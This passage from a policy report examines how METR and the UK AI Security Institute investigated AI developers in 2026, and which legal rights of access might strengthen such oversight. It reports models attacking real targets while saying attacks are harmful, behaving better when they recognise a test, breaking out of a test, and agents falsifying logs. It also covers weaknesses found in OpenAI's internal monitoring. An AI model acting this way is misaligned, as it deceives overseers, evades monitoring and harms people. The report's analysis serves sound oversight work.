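The figures for Anthropic's staff time and interviews come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They imply that METR spent around 140 working days, compared with 18 days on site at OpenAI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

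Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence, saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its speed would help its competitors. But a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and the public could not tell which it was doing. METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

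Long access therefore produced a well-informed judgement that outsiders mostly have to take on trust, while they can examine the judgement from the much shorter visit to OpenAI more closely. This difference is probably due in large part to what each inquiry studied, because a developer's research methods are more valuable to competitors than a record of its agents' misbehaviour.

The work also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI had sped up the company's work a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the company's best estimate was a speed-up by a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97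 from one of the private report's indicators.

The public statement sounded much more certain than the company was, though it was not false. This mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An official could learn a lot with very little effort by asking a developer for the private version of a public safety report.

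In May, before it got this access, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic invited METR back anyway, which suggests that an evaluator can publish criticism without losing access. But we hear only from evaluators that developers have let in, and Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, may have welcomed a finding of rapid progress.

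METR was also due to examine Anthropic's own break-ins. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes several reviews of Anthropic's models and risk reports, but no investigation of those incidents.

### Running the test again

A transcript shows what a model did on one occasion. To find out why, investigators often need to change one detail and run the model again. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 in the summer and found that giving the model stronger signs that it was attacking a real organisation made little difference to its behaviour.

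The UK AI Security Institute did something similar with its own July test, in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. When the institute asked it separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

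This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved. The institute did not have to rely on Anthropic's experiments, and the two reached compatible results from different incidents. Interviewing the model would have misled the institute, because the model's stated view of an attack was a poor guide to whether it would carry one out.

The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less. But they also more often said that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Even an investigator with unlimited use of a model faces this problem, which is likely to get harder as models get better at recognising tests.

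The institute was well placed to run these experiments because it had designed the original test and could use the model. Wijk and colleagues had neither advantage. They could read the internal model's reasoning at length, but could not change the instructions to see whether the model would still attack Hugging Face.

### Legal rights of access

Neither the British institute nor METR has the legal power to demand a model. The EU's AI Office does, under two articles of the AI Act that have applied since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

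Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they are obeying the law. Its request must explain the purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a Europe-wide danger. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a software connection or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It could therefore hire researchers like Wijk and Cotra and give them a legal right of access. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives misleading answers.

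These are the strongest official powers of their kind, but they might not have covered the most important model in the Hugging Face case. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol but never intended to release the internal model that ran about 95% of the agents. The Commission could argue that a developer's duty to manage risk extends to how it tests and trains related models, but OpenAI could reasonably argue otherwise. The two articles also do not mention interviewing staff or working at a company's offices, which proved very useful at OpenAI. In early December the powers were only four months old and did not yet have much of a record.

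American officials have nothing similar. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators who worked at a company all year would already know how it stored its logs and whom to ask about them. They might also notice an alert like the one on 27 June on the day it happened, in time to stop the test.

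Nuclear power gives some idea of how well this kind of access could work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's lid, a problem the resident inspectors had not recognised. The plant's operator later admitted that its employees had knowingly given the regulator false information, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million. Inspectors on site can see far more than officials in Washington, but they still need to know what to look for and have time to check what the company tells them.

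### Which limits a legal power would remove

| Limit on the 2026 investigations | Would a legal right of access remove it? |
|---|---|
| Developers could refuse or withdraw access | Yes, if courts enforced the right quickly |
| OpenAI chose the questions and dates | Yes |
| Researchers could not run the main model | Probably, if the law covered unreleased models and the developer had kept a copy |
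| Developers removed evidence from published reports | Only partly: officials could see it, but trade-secret rules would still keep much of it from the public |
| Researchers ran out of time | Only if the government hired enough skilled people |
| Agents had falsified some records | No |
| AI readers made mistakes | No |

A right to use unreleased models would probably help most, because investigators could test explanations directly, as the British institute did. But running a model that has already broken out of one test is dangerous, and OpenAI had a good reason to lock it away. The law would have to provide for a secure place to run such models, perhaps in the developer's own building with outside security staff checking the arrangements.

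Hiring would be harder for a government than for METR, which received about $71 million in funding commitments in six months in 2026. Access also makes investigators a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A government team with permanent access to several developers' unreleased models would be a much more attractive target.

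Compulsion could also make people less helpful. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had assembled the data and pointed out its gaps, which saved the visitors a lot of time. Staff who expected their answers to be used in a prosecution would probably want a lawyer present and say less. Officials could reduce this risk by keeping safety investigators separate from those who impose fines, as many countries already do for air accidents.

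Officials can deal with falsified records only before an incident, by requiring developers to store logs where agents cannot change them. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as they do their most critical security systems. Later that month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.
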